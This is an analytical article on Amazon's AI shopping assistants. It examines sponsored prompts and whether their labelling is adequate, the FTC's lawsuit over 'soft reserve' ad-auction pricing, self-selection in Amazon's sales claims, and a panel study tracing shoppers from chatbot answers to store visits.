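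A randomized experiment would avoid most of these problems. Amazon could withhold a brand's prompts at random from some of the shoppers due to see them, then count what everyone in both groups bought from the brand over the following weeks, including shoppers who never clicked an ad. Amazon may have done something like this, but the only source given with the June 22 figures is an Amazon study of US data from 2026.

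According to that announcement, 7 in 10 customers who buy after clicking a Sponsored Brands prompt are new to the brand. That figure alone doesn't show that prompts bring in new business, because many buyers would be new to the brand however they found it. Most people, for example, don't buy lamps often enough to be loyal to a lamp brand. It would be more useful to compare the figure with the share of new customers among people who bought through the same brand's ads without prompts.

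### When advice includes advertising

Amazon argues that ads are more useful in a conversation because the shopper has said what they need. A shopper who asks for "the best lamp for my kid's room" gives more detail than one who types "lamp", so an advertiser with a suitable product has a better chance of reaching someone who wants it.

However, the assistant has the same information when it picks products without payment. The advertised lamp should therefore be compared with the lamp it displaced from the answer. The advertised one could be relevant and still be worse or more expensive. When a parent asks for the "best" lamp, it isn't obvious why a seller's bid should affect the assistant's judgment.

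In his TechRadar article on Rufus, Eric Hal Schwartz expected sponsored products to appear in comparisons or early in lists of gift ideas, as though advertising were one more category of information. He meant this more as a prediction than an objection.

People in advertising have had different complaints. In Digiday's *Amazon’s latest ad format offers a glimpse of advertising’s agentic future*, Mike Feldman of the commerce agency Flywheel called paid placement a "tax" on brands that don't do well in unpaid results. Chance Chapman of the agency VML said that marketers still wanted to know how assistants generate recommendations and how to measure incremental results. Shoppers probably can't tell why a product was recommended either.

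In survey results reported by Digital Commerce 360, 16.5% of shoppers worried that AI would steer them toward products retailers wanted to sell. This doesn't show whether shoppers recognize the ads, because someone who hasn't noticed them may be unconcerned. To test the labels, researchers would have to show people a conversation and then ask which products advertisers had paid to include.

Defenders of Amazon's ads have long pointed to their labels. Years ago, the consumer advocate Edgar Dworsky said he had no problem with the ads in Amazon's ordinary search results because the company clearly marked them as sponsored, according to HeraldNet's *Ad business a boon for Amazon but a turn-off for shoppers*. Shoppers can easily see which product a label refers to in a list, but in an AI answer they can't tell from a label beside a product whether the sentence recommending it is also part of the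 ad.

Prompts make this harder. In Intentwise's example, the "sponsored" notice was on the question, and the answer came before the product ad. Shoppers could reasonably take that answer for neutral advice. Amazon compares prompts to a knowledgeable sales associate, but customers in a shop usually know that the associate is there to sell. Amazon's assistant answers both sponsored and unsponsored questions.

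Amazon's customer help page "About Alexa for Shopping" covers privacy and feedback but doesn't mention ads. The text of Amazon's March and June announcements to advertisers doesn't describe how the ads are labeled either, so the best available description of a prompt's label comes from an outside company and dates from the beta.

US law allows paid recommendations but not deceptive ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that rule, said in a 2015 policy statement that an ad can be deceptive if its format misleads people about whether it is an ad, even if its product claims are true. In 2013, FTC staff had told search companies, including shopping sites, to distinguish paid results with clear labels and visual cues, since people expect ordinary results to be ranked by relevance. Neither document was written for AI answers, but the FTC considers the overall impression an ad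 gives, so a small label on a question might not be enough if shoppers take the answer that follows for independent advice.

Amazon's next ad format, Branded Conversations, may be more clearly labeled because the label would be on the answer itself. The format is due in the United States in January 2027. Brands will supply information for the assistant to use, such as how a product differs from its competitors. The answers will be marked as advertising, and shoppers will be able to see that the brand provided information, according to Sostav's *Amazon запускает новый рекламный формат* (2026), a Russian trade report.

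Advertisers' spending can also affect answers in ways that an ad label would not reveal. The agency Tinuiti described a planned format in which advertisers pay per click to ask verified shoppers for reviews. It recommended the format partly because reviews help Alexa match products to shoppers' questions. A lamp that gathered more reviews this way might do better in unpaid answers.

*Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026) notes that when Amazon introduced text ordering in November, it did not say whether the conversations would include ads, which remains unclear.

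## What court filings show about the price of sponsored listings

On August 31, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sued Amazon in federal court in Seattle over how it prices clicks on ads in its store. They allege that Amazon told advertisers it used one pricing rule while secretly using another that cost them more. Many of these advertisers may now have ads in Amazon's AI answers, because their existing campaigns are automatically eligible.

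The FTC described auctions for ads that run alongside search results, and the lawsuit does not appear to be about AI-generated answers. PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*, a detailed account of the 181-page complaint, doesn't mention ads in Rufus or Alexa for Shopping. Most of the pricing figures end in 2024, more than a year before Amazon began charging for sponsored prompts.

The case still matters because the same auctions set the price of clicks on sponsored prompts. If the FTC is right about how the auctions work, the lamp seller who bid 80 cents may often pay the full 80 cents when a shopper clicks on a question about the lamp.

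### How relevance changes a second-price auction

In a simple second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only enough to beat the runner-up. Someone who bids $5 against a rival's $2 pays $2.01. This makes it fairly safe to bid what a click is worth, because the rival's bid sets the price. Search advertising uses a version called the generalized second-price auction, or GSP, which fills several ad places at once. Each winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the ad ranked below it.

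Amazon also considers relevance, meaning how likely a shopper is to find an ad useful. According to Amazon, hundreds of thousands of ads may compete in a single search. Its software cuts them to fewer than a thousand by removing the less relevant ones, then scores the rest on relevance and bid. Amazon has not published the formula, but the usual textbook method is to multiply relevance by the bid.

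In an example with invented numbers, Advertiser A bids $2.00 and has a relevance of 0.05, meaning that 5% of the shoppers who see the ad are expected to click on it. Advertiser B bids $3.00 and has a relevance of 0.03. A's score is 0.10 and B's is 0.09, so A wins with the lower bid. Amazon has a financial reason to prefer A. If a thousand shoppers saw each ad, A's would be expected to get 50 clicks, worth up to $100, and B's would be expected to get 30, worth up to $90.

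A then pays the least that keeps it ahead of B. That price is B's score divided by A's relevance, 0.09 / 0.05, or about $1.80. If A's ad were more appealing and had a relevance of 0.09, A would pay only about $1.00. A more relevant ad costs less per click, as long as rival bids set the price.

Amazon says that about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and that the average winner ranked about 128th by bid. If those figures are right, relevance strongly affects which ads Amazon selects. The lawsuit is about how much the winners paid, which these figures don't show.

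The FTC says Amazon told advertisers that the winner pays one cent more than the next highest bidder. That rule makes no sense in this example, because B bid more than A. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) gives a more careful version, in which the winner pays the minimum needed to beat the second-place bid in a ranking that includes relevance.

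### What the soft reserve adds

A reserve price is normally a minimum that a seller sets before an auction. Amazon has one, which it calls a hard reserve, and an ad must clear it to compete. Amazon says this minimum helps cover its costs.

The lawsuit concerns a different number, the "soft reserve", which Amazon describes as its estimate of what an ad placement is worth. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Amazon applies the soft reserve after running the auction and calculating the GSP price. If the soft reserve is higher, Amazon can charge that instead, according to Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*. The charge cannot exceed the winner's bid.

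In the invented example, A bid $2.00 and the auction price was $1.80:

| Soft reserve | What A pays | Increase over the auction price |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $1.80 | None |
| $1.90 | $1.90 | 10 cents |
| $2.40 | $2.00 | 20 cents |

In the last row, A gets the place even though the soft reserve is higher than its bid. A hard reserve of $2.40 would have kept A out of the auction. A wins in every row, so the shopper sees the same ad whatever the soft reserve is. Value Added Resource quotes an internal Amazon document that makes the same point: "advertisers must pay more for the same advertising."

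Amazon doesn't dispute that soft reserves exist. It says that a winner who bids above both reserves pays the soft reserve, and a winner who bids above only the hard reserve pays its full bid. Taken literally, this would mean A pays $1.50 in the first row, less than the price needed to beat B, so Amazon has probably left out a step. Its main reply is that no advertiser pays more than its bid, which is also true in the FTC's version. That limits what a seller can be charged, but it doesn't settle whether Amazon misled sellers about how much less than their bids they would pay.

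The two sides also explain the change differently. Amazon says that as it gave relevance more weight, winning bids fell and premium places sold for less than their market value. The FTC says Amazon was unhappy with its auction revenue. These explanations overlap, since a company that thinks it is selling ad space too cheaply is unhappy with its revenue, but they differ on what "market value" means. The FTC quotes an Amazon employee as saying that the surcharges produced higher prices than competition between advertisers could.

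Since 2022, Amazon has set soft reserves for Sponsored Products mainly from a forecast of the sales each click will produce, according to PPC Land's *Amazon ad surcharge*. The FTC alleges that Amazon adjusted the reserves to keep advertisers' return on ad spend (the sales an ad produces divided by its cost) at a level Amazon chose. For example, if Amazon expected a click to produce $10 in sales and wanted advertisers to get $5 in sales for each dollar they spent, it would set the soft reserve at $2.

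This method could raise the price of a click in a conversation with the assistant. A shopper who has described exactly what they need may be more likely to buy, which could raise the forecast to $12 and the soft reserve to $2.40. An advertiser that had bid at least that much would pay 40 cents more for the click. There is no evidence that Amazon prices clicks in AI answers this way. If it does, Amazon would keep some of the benefit of the better matching it promotes to advertisers.

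### How often advertisers paid their full bid

Accounts of when the practice began differ by about a year, mainly because they cover different kinds of ads. The FTC and the California attorney general give 2019. PPC Land reports that, according to the complaint, soft reserves began in late 2018 for Sponsored Brands and in mid-2019 for Sponsored Products, the larger program. They reached Display Ads by 2023. Amazon gives no start date in its reply.

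The complaint's most important figures show how often Sponsored Products advertisers paid exactly what they had bid:

| Period | Share of clicks charged at the full bid |
|---|---|
| Five weeks in September and October 2020 | 4% |
| 2021 | 30% to 40% |
| 2022 | 70% |
| Five weeks in October and November 2023 | 52% to 64% |
| 2024 | About 80% |

The 2020 and 2023 figures come from weekly internal reports, so they may not be comparable with the others. This could explain why the share seems to fall in 2023. Even so, the overall increase is very large. In an ordinary second-price auction, a winner pays its full bid only when the runner-up bids almost as much, and it is hard to believe this happened on 80% of clicks.

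These shares don't show how much extra advertisers paid. In the example, charging A its full $2.00 bid adds 20 cents. If B's score had been only 0.03, the auction price would have been about 60 cents, and charging the full bid would have added $1.40. Each case would count as one click at the full bid. The average surcharge would show the difference, but the version of the complaint released in August left that figure out.

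Amazon replies that the average price of a click on Sponsored Products search ads, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024. That is evidence against a sharp rise in click prices, but it doesn't show whether advertisers would have paid less without the soft reserve.

Amazon also says that the average winning bid fell by 50% over the same period, although its summary gives the end year as 2025. If both averages cover the same clicks, prices at least doubled as a share of winning bids. In an invented example, an advertiser bids $2.00 and pays 90 cents in 2019, then bids $1.00 and still pays 90 cents in 2024. Together, the two figures fit the FTC's claim that advertisers came to pay closer to their full bids, though Amazon presents them as signs of good value.

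Amazon says conversion rates for individual Sponsored Products advertisers rose by more than 24% from 2021 to 2025, and it credits its improvements in relevance. If a click costs $1 and 10% of clicks lead to an order, the advertiser spends $10 per order. Raising the conversion rate by 24%, to 12.4%, cuts that to about $8. But the soft reserve doesn't choose which ads appear, so on the FTC's account Amazon could have improved relevance without adding it.

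### An overcharge or a saving

The FTC estimates that the surcharges probably brought Amazon tens of billions of dollars, and the California attorney general puts the amount at more than $20 billion. The suit covers about 1.2 million brands and sellers, according to NPR's *The U.S. sues Amazon again*. The FTC says that more than 500,000 of Amazon's advertising customers are small or medium-sized businesses. An equal split of $20 billion would be about $17,000 per advertiser, but large advertisers must have paid much more than small ones.

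Amazon estimates that advertisers saved more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025. It gets this figure by comparing its auction with one that ranks ads only by bid. The FTC compares what Amazon charged with the price its auction had calculated before applying the soft reserve.

The earlier example shows how both sides' arithmetic can be correct. If Amazon ranked only by bid, B would win and pay $2.01. In the relevance-weighted auction with a soft reserve of $2.40, A wins and pays $2.00. The click price is one cent lower by Amazon's method, but A pays 20 cents too much by the FTC's method because the auction price was $1.80.

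The FTC's comparison suits a deception claim better because it uses the price Amazon had led advertisers to expect. Amazon's comparison shows that relevance-weighted ranking may be better for advertisers than ranking by bid alone, but the FTC isn't asking Amazon to rank by bid alone. The $8 billion estimate also assumes that advertisers would have bid the same in either auction, an assumption Amazon itself calls flawed.

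The surcharges in the FTC's total also don't show, on their own, exactly what honest pricing would have cost advertisers, who might have bid less if they had known they would often pay their full bids. In January 2025, Amazon's engineers and scientists tried to estimate part of this by calculating how much advertisers would save that year if they lowered each bid to the minimum needed to win. They noted that the true figure was probably higher. Their estimate might be the most useful number in the case, but the August version of the complaint left it out too.

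These figures also don't show whether shoppers paid more. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said advertisers largely passed the higher costs on to consumers. Amazon replied that the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices and that the FTC's own damages model assumes advertisers passed on none of the cost.

### What advertisers could have known

Advertisers who know they will pay their own bid have a reason to lower it gradually until they start losing, a practice called bid shading. The FTC alleges that Amazon hid the soft reserve to prevent this.

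In February 2024, according to PPC Land, the chief executive of an advertiser asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 when competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2.00. He was told that the next bid generally determined the price, and was given an example in which a $2.00 bidder paid $1.01. He wrote back that he had therefore bid $5 on every keyword. If the soft reserve worked as the FTC alleges, he could have paid up to $5 for each click.

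Amazon says the FTC has relied on a few simplified or outdated explanations that hardly anyone saw. Three of the training courses had 1,849 enrollments in total, and 928 people watched one of the videos over two and a half years. Since 2018, the tool for creating campaigns has told advertisers that a bid is the most they could pay. The small audiences weaken the FTC's claim that the courses misled advertisers generally. But the complaint also cites sales presentations to companies including Sony and Samsung, as well as outside agencies that repeated the one-cent rule to their clients.

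A better argument for Amazon is that advertisers respond to their results, regardless of what they have read about the auction. Amazon reports that 80% of bid changes on clicked Sponsored Products search ads came within a day of a previous change. But because that figure counts changes rather than advertisers, a small number of advertisers using automated tools could have made most of the changes while many small sellers rarely changed their bids.

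Advertisers also had limited information to respond to. Amazon's reports group results by keyword and don't show the price of each click or the runner-up's bid. Its automatic bidding can raise a bid by up to 900% for some ad placements, so a seller may not know what bid entered the auction. Amazon argues that advertisers couldn't easily plan around reserve prices because nobody can predict them. Dina (2026), in *Amazon's answer to the FTC is that the auction is unknowable*, treats this as a concession, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that advertisers understood what they were buying.

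In December 2021, according to the complaint, Amazon effectively removed a limit on the surcharges, and prices jumped over the next five days. More than twenty agencies and advertisers complained. Amazon prepared a reply that attributed the increase to Black Friday and Cyber Monday shopping patterns. Some advertisers clearly noticed a sudden change in their costs, which is consistent with Amazon's argument, but they couldn't find out what had caused it. Sponsored listings in AI answers apparently have no separate report, so they would be even harder to check.

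Amazon first mentioned reserve prices on its advertising support site on October 30, 2025, without defining them. In March 2026, it added that the price could exceed the runner-up's bid but not the advertiser's maximum. Sellers who read that page are now better warned, but they still can't tell how much of a particular charge comes from the soft reserve.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The August lawsuit is a consumer protection case. The FTC wants a permanent injunction, and the states are also seeking refunds and civil penalties. The California attorney general says the deceptive surcharges are continuing. Amazon denies deceiving or harming advertisers and says it will defend itself in court.

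Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026) reports that the FTC and the states released a less redacted version of the complaint in early November. It alleges that Amazon secretly raised ad prices by as much as 250% to bring in an extra $87 million worldwide, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. The 250% is a maximum, so it doesn't show what a typical advertiser paid. The FTC and the states have yet to prove these allegations.

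In a separate antitrust case filed in 2023, the FTC and a group of states allege that Amazon knowingly showed shoppers irrelevant ads that crowded out better organic search results, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Flooded Search Results With Irrelevant Sponsored Ads, FTC Alleges*. The trial is due to start in late March 2027, but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether to postpone it.

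## What usage, sales and browsing records show

Amazon says that people who use its shopping assistant buy more than people who don't. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the assistant increases purchases, because people who are about to buy something have more reason to ask about it. The most careful records come from outside Amazon and track shoppers from an AI answer to a store, but those answers came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

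### Amazon's figures

On October 30, 2025, Jassy told analysts that customers who used Rufus during a shopping trip were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. He also said Rufus was on track to deliver more than $10 billion in "incremental annualized sales", according to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He did not explain in his opening remarks how Amazon calculated either figure, and Amazon's press release also gave the 60% figure without a method.

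In February, Amazon (2026) raised the sales estimate to nearly $12 billion and the number of customers to more than 300 million. After Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus, Jassy compared spending per order instead. The July figure comes from *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* (PYMNTS, 2026), and the October figure comes from *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026).

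| Date | Use of the assistant | Buying |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | 250 million customers so far that year; interactions up 210% in a year | Users 60% more likely to complete a purchase; on track for over $10 billion in incremental annualized sales |
| February 5, 2026 | More than 300 million customers | Nearly $12 billion in incremental annualized sales |
| July 30, 2026 | Active users nearly doubled during the quarter; interactions more than five times the level of a year earlier | US users spend over 40% more per order |
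| October 29, 2026 | More than 400 million customers in 12 months; interactions up 570% in a year | US users spend 50% more per order |

Use has very likely grown quickly. The number of active users probably jumped in the second quarter of 2026, which included both the search bar launch and Prime Day. But Amazon doesn't define an "interaction" in these announcements. If it counts every typed question that gets an AI answer, moving the assistant into the search bar would raise the total even if people shopped exactly as before.

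### How a 60% gap can appear without any effect

Suppose 2,000 people visit Amazon. Half are set on buying something, and 20% of them do. The other half are browsing, and 5% of them buy. An assistant is available, but it changes nobody's decision. Of the people set on buying, 40% use it, compared with 8% of the browsers.

| | Set on buying | Browsing | Both groups | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
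| People who use the assistant | 400 | 80 | 480 | |
| Purchases they make | 80 | 4 | 84 | 17.5% |
| People who don't use it | 600 | 920 | 1,520 | |
| Purchases they make | 120 | 46 | 166 | 10.9% |

Shoppers who use the assistant buy at a rate of 17.5%, compared with 10.9% for everyone else, which makes users 60% more likely to buy. But within each group of shoppers, people buy at the same rate whether or not they use the assistant. The whole gap exists because the groups that buy more also use the assistant more, which is known as self-selection.

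If the assistant raised purchases among its users by 10%, the gap would grow from 60% to about 76%. Someone who saw only the 76% could not tell that the true effect was 10%. Self-selection can also make a helpful assistant look useless. If people mostly turned to it for difficult choices, such as a mattress, many might leave without buying anything.

Jassy counted shopping trips, which also complicates the comparison because a person who spends 20 minutes in the store has more time both to open the assistant and to buy something than a person who leaves after one minute. Some customers may also have chosen a product before opening the assistant and only want to know when it will arrive.

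The newer figures on spending per order have a similar weakness, because the average can be higher among people who use the assistant even if it doesn't change what anyone spends. Suppose orders are either $20 for household supplies or $120 for an item such as a coffee grinder. If a fifth of non-users' orders are large, their average order is $40. If two-fifths of users' orders are large, their average is $60, or 50% more.

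Amazon's query routing probably accounts for part of this difference. It sends comparisons of espresso machines to the assistant but not searches for bananas, so purchases made after using the assistant will tend to be more expensive even if it doesn't influence what people buy. Average order size also excludes shoppers who didn't buy anything, so it could rise while the number of orders fell.

If the 60% gap arose mostly because keen shoppers were more likely to use Rufus, it should have shrunk after the May launch, when AI answers reached people who had never opened Rufus. Neither PYMNTS nor Herrera reports an updated purchase completion rate, however, and the change in order size from July to October can't show whether the gap shrank.

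### What the $12 billion might include

The sales estimate should be more informative, because it is supposed to count only incremental sales. The only account of the method is in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025), which covers the earlier $10 billion figure. According to Smith, Amazon used an internal measure called "downstream impact", which tracks purchases made within seven days of a conversation with Rufus.

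Under that rule, if a customer asks about coffee grinders on Monday and buys one on Thursday, Amazon can connect the sale to Rufus. This is a reasonable way to find purchases Rufus might have influenced, but it doesn't show how many Rufus caused. For the useless assistant above, the rule would count at least 84 purchases, all of which would have happened without it.

To calculate incremental sales from connected sales, Amazon must subtract the purchases people would have made anyway. Smith's description doesn't include this step. Amazon may do it well, perhaps using experiments it hasn't published, or it may compare users with similar customers, which would leave some of the self-selection in place.

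Amazon's estimate is also annualized, which usually means projecting sales from a shorter period over a full year, so $1 billion in one month becomes $12 billion. Use of Rufus grew quickly during 2025. If Amazon based its estimate on the final months, its actual extra sales that year would be well below $12 billion.

The amount is large but not implausible. It equals about $40 for each of the 300 million customers, or 1.7% of Amazon's $716.9 billion in 2025 net sales. The percentage is only a guide to scale, since net sales include cloud computing and, for third-party sales, count only Amazon's fees and not the full price the customer paid.

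Rufus could shift a great deal of business between third-party sellers, who accounted for 62% of the units Amazon sold in the third quarter of 2025, without changing Amazon's incremental sales total. If it persuades 100 people to buy one seller's grinder instead of another's, Amazon's incremental sales may be zero, but one seller has gained 100 orders that the other lost.

According to an April 2025 Business Insider report cited by Smith, Amazon projected in internal planning documents that Rufus would generate more than $700 million in indirect operating profit that year and $1.2 billion by 2027. Those projections included revenue from ads in Rufus's responses, so Rufus could look successful by that measure if it sold more ad clicks, even if customers bought nothing extra.

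### What outsiders recorded on Black Friday

Sensor Tower, which sells data on app use, found that customers using Rufus accounted for 30% of sessions in Amazon's app on November 1, 2025, and 40% on Black Friday, November 28.

Its most widely repeated result, reported in *Rufus surges Amazon Black Friday purchases by 100%* (Çıtak, 2025), was that the number of sessions that involved Rufus and ended in a purchase doubled on Black Friday compared with the previous 30 days. This does not necessarily mean that Rufus became twice as persuasive, as a simple example shows.

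In a hypothetical example, 100 sessions end in a purchase on an ordinary day, 30 of them with Rufus. On Black Friday, the total rises to 150 and Rufus's share rises to 40%. Purchase sessions with Rufus double from 30 to 60, while those without it rise 29%, from 70 to 90. The difference in growth comes entirely from more people using Rufus on a busy day.

*From Scroll to Sold* (Simpson, 2026) followed 60,000 US Amazon shoppers for Sensor Tower over a longer season. During the holidays, sessions with Rufus rose nearly 90% from their October level, while other sessions hardly increased. Simpson attributes the spike to shoppers with stronger intent. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies self-selection, because people who already wanted to buy would be the ones who chose to use Rufus.

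Sensor Tower's shares allow a rough check on Amazon's 60% figure. Suppose Rufus was involved in 30% of shopping trips and made those trips 60% more likely to end in a purchase. If 10 of every 100 trips would have ended in a purchase without Rufus, 11.8 would with it. About 15% of all purchases would then be ones that would not have happened without Rufus. That share of Amazon's $426.3 billion in North American sales in 2025 is about $65 billion, more than five times Amazon's own estimate.

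The two Amazon figures would be consistent only if customers used Rufus on about 5% of shopping trips. This calculation is rough because it combines a November share of app sessions with a full year of sales, and the North American total includes more than online orders. Still, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that Amazon's analysts attribute most of the 60% gap to something other than Rufus.

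### Did Rufus reduce 50 choices to five?

In April 2026 Justin Leigh, chief executive of Workflow Labs, published an analysis of how Rufus changes product discovery. According to PPC Land, the analysis found that Rufus narrowed a traditional page of 50 results to about five named products and handled 38% of all Amazon sessions on Black Friday 2025.

The 38% may not be the company's own finding. Kadar, in *Amazon Rufus Hit 38% Adoption on Black Friday*, attributes the same percentage to another company, Azoma.ai, and says it was about 30% two weeks earlier. A developer's blog post is a weak source for this, but the figure is close to Sensor Tower's 40%, so about two-fifths is believable. "Handled" is probably too strong, because a visit in which a shopper asked Rufus one question and then spent half an hour in the ordinary results could count as a Rufus session.

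PPC Land's account of the 50-to-five claim doesn't give the number of queries tested, the products involved or Workflow Labs' counting method, and it doesn't describe what the company sells. If Workflow Labs advises brands on appearing in AI answers, as many firms that publish such analyses do, it benefits when brands believe only five places are left. Its figure is better treated as a plausible impression than a measurement.

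A conversational answer names fewer products than a results page, but shoppers don't seriously consider 50 coffee grinders anyway. If someone normally looks at the first eight, an answer with five is a modest reduction. It may be no reduction for someone who would have opened only three product pages. Amazon can also show an AI answer and a list of results together, so the other products can stay visible.

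The number of products each person sees is also a poor guide to how many different products all shoppers see between them. A thousand people who get the same page see 50 grinders in total. If the assistant shows each of them five grinders chosen for their kitchen and budget, they could see several hundred between them. It would be much worse for small sellers if everyone got the same popular five, because 45 sellers would lose their place. Only repeated tests with many accounts could show which of these is happening.

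### Why advertising revenue doesn't settle the matter

Advertising revenue seems a more reliable measure because Amazon reports it every quarter. If AI answers replaced pages of sponsored listings, Amazon would have less ad space to sell, and its ad business might slow.

Amazon's advertising revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the launch of Alexa for Shopping. It rose 11% from a year earlier to $19.64 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Growth had been 26% in the second quarter and 22% in each of the four quarters before that, excluding currency effects, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026).

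Most of the slowdown comes from a change in the timing of Prime Day, when advertisers spend heavily. The event fell entirely in the third quarter in 2025, but Amazon moved it to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, according to Amazon (2026). This made the second quarter of 2026 look unusually strong and the third unusually weak. Amazon's total sales in North America followed the same pattern, rising 16% in the second quarter, according to Amazon (2026), and 6% in the third.

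Combining the two quarters removes this distortion, because each year's total includes one Prime Day. Advertising revenue for the two quarters rose from $33.4 billion to $39.4 billion, or 18%. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the earnings call, says that Prime Day and other temporary factors reduced third-quarter ad growth by about 8.5 percentage points. Adding those points back to the reported 11% gives about 19.5%.

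Both results are slightly below the earlier 22%, so some slowdown may remain. Blaming it on AI answers would be a mistake, because Amazon mentioned "a couple other timing factors" without identifying them in its written explanation, and its advertising total also includes video ads and display ads on other companies' sites. The assistant also launched halfway through the strong second quarter, so the reasoning that blames it for the weak third quarter could also credit it with the second.

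Even revenue from sponsored listings alone would be hard to interpret, because Amazon could sell fewer clicks at higher prices and still report steady growth. Jassy said that outside shopping agents had not caused the weaker ad performance. According to Constantin, he expects growth to return to the high teens in the holiday quarter. Even if it does, AI answers could still have affected advertisers.

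### Following shoppers from an answer to a store

A better approach is to record an AI answer and then track what the same person does next. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) does this with a consumer panel in two English-speaking markets. Panel members agreed to let the panel record the web pages they visited and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The study covers visits to twenty large online retailers from February to October 2026.

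Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, whose business concerns how brands appear in AI answers. The company stands to gain from evidence that such answers matter. The researchers also withhold the size of the panel as commercially sensitive. The study's design is still much stronger than a comparison of users with non-users.

Iannelli and Ai looked for answers that named one of the retailers and used a language model to sort them by whether they named a specific product there, suggested the store for what the person needed, or only mentioned it. For their main results, they kept answers in which the chatbot had brought up the store and the person had not visited it in the previous week. They counted what the person did over the next 24 hours and compared it with the same person's behavior 14, 21 and 28 days earlier.

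| Per 100 answers naming a specific product | Earlier weeks | Within a day of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the product by name | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Opened any product page at the named store | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Opened the named product's page there | 0.02 | 2.07 |
| Opened a page there for a product the answer did not name | 1.4 | 2.6 to 3.5 |

Visits to the named product rose about a hundredfold, but from almost nothing, and about 98 of every 100 answers led to no such visit within a day. Some people may have visited later, lost interest or gone to a different store, which the measure doesn't count. More people searched for the product by name than visited it, which suggests that many kept researching it somewhere.

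Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences, such as a habit of shopping often, but not the effect of when a need arises. A person whose coffee grinder broke yesterday is more likely both to ask a chatbot about grinders and to visit a store, whatever the chatbot recommends.

To deal with this, Iannelli and Ai paired each answer with one that somebody else had received. Both answers named the same store in the same month, for the same kind of request and product category. On days when people opened a product page at the named store, 44% viewed a product from their own answer and only 1.5% viewed one from the other person's answer. The need to replace a broken grinder can't easily explain why someone looks at the particular grinder the chatbot named rather than at others.

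This is the study's most convincing result, but some of the match between answers and visits could come from what the shoppers asked for rather than from the chatbot's influence. Two people can both ask for a coffee grinder when one wants a quiet hand grinder for camping and the other an electric one for espresso. An ordinary search might have led each of them to the same model the chatbot suggested.

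The researchers also checked whether people were just more active online around the time they asked. Visits to the named products did not rise around moments when the same person had been similarly active, at a similar time of day, but had received no answer naming any of the stores. The main result also held in the earlier part of the study, from February to June. Of the people who opened a product page in those months, 42% viewed a product from their own answer, compared with 1.2% who viewed one from someone else's answer. The researchers had fixed their plan for the core analyses before collecting those months' data.

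The study used a language model to match pages to answers, and a human reader checked a sample without seeing the model's decisions. The reader confirmed 93% of the matches after an answer but only 54% of the much rarer matches from earlier weeks. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated increase from 2.0 to 1.9 visits per 100 answers.

Visits to the named product rose more after answers that quoted a price, by about 0.9 per 100. They also rose more after ChatGPT's answers than after Gemini's. A link to the store made no detectable difference. These comparisons are between different answers given to different people, so adding a price would not necessarily bring a seller more visitors. Chatbots may quote prices more often to people who are already close to buying.

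### Why stores miss the chatbot's role

After chatbot answers that recommended a product or store, 89% of store visits showed no sign that the person had clicked a link from the chatbot. More than half followed a web search, about the same share as for people's usual visits. Half of the first visits after a specific recommendation came within 19 minutes, so many people apparently read the answer, searched for the product and then went to look at it. Those visits would be credited to the search engine in the store's own records.

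The 89% overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes visits people would have made anyway. Of the extra visits alone, 81% showed no sign of the link. The link mattered much more for people who had not visited the store in the past week. After an answer naming a specific product, 42.5% of their extra visits came through the link, compared with 16.8% for recent visitors.

A chatbot outside Amazon might recommend a seller's coffee grinder, and the shopper might then search Amazon for it by name. If the seller bids on that name, it could pay for a click from someone who had already chosen the product, and the campaign would look more effective than it was. The seller could not tell from its ad report that a chatbot had prompted the search.

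Amazon can record the question, the answer, the click and the order, so it could calculate the study's measures for Alexa for Shopping and add purchases. Sellers don't have the data to do this because their reports don't separate most visits that begin in a conversation from other visits. Shoppers probably visit named products more often on Amazon than in the study, since the product is one tap away, but nobody outside the company has measured this.

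After reaching the store, people viewed at least two products in 31.4% of these visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. They used the store's own recommendations about as often as usual. This is some evidence that an AI answer doesn't limit shoppers to the few products it names. This finding may apply less to Amazon's assistant, which can keep answering questions and suggesting alternatives after the shopper arrives.

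The study did not track purchases, so it can't show whether people bought the named product or one they found while browsing. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that some people may have intended to make these visits before the conversation. As a better test, they suggest having a chatbot pick at random from several suitable products and measuring where people go next.

### Clicks under Google's AI summaries

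Evidence from Google seems to point the other way. Iannelli and Ai cite a Pew Research Center finding that people click on search results less often when an AI summary appears above them. If the same happened on Amazon, both organic and sponsored listings below an AI overview would lose visitors.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. A person might read Google's summary about coffee grinders, click on nothing, and then search for one of the grinders by name. The first search counts as a lost click, although the summary may have led to a store visit a few minutes later. Iannelli and Ai did not detect a drop in the total number of searches people made on the day they received an answer.

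The searches that get summaries also differ from those that don't. The study of Google's results described earlier found that Google shows summaries far more often for questions than for shopping searches. Someone who asks how to clean a grinder may need only a sentence, while someone who types a store's name almost always wants to click. So part of the difference in clicks would exist even if Google removed the summaries.

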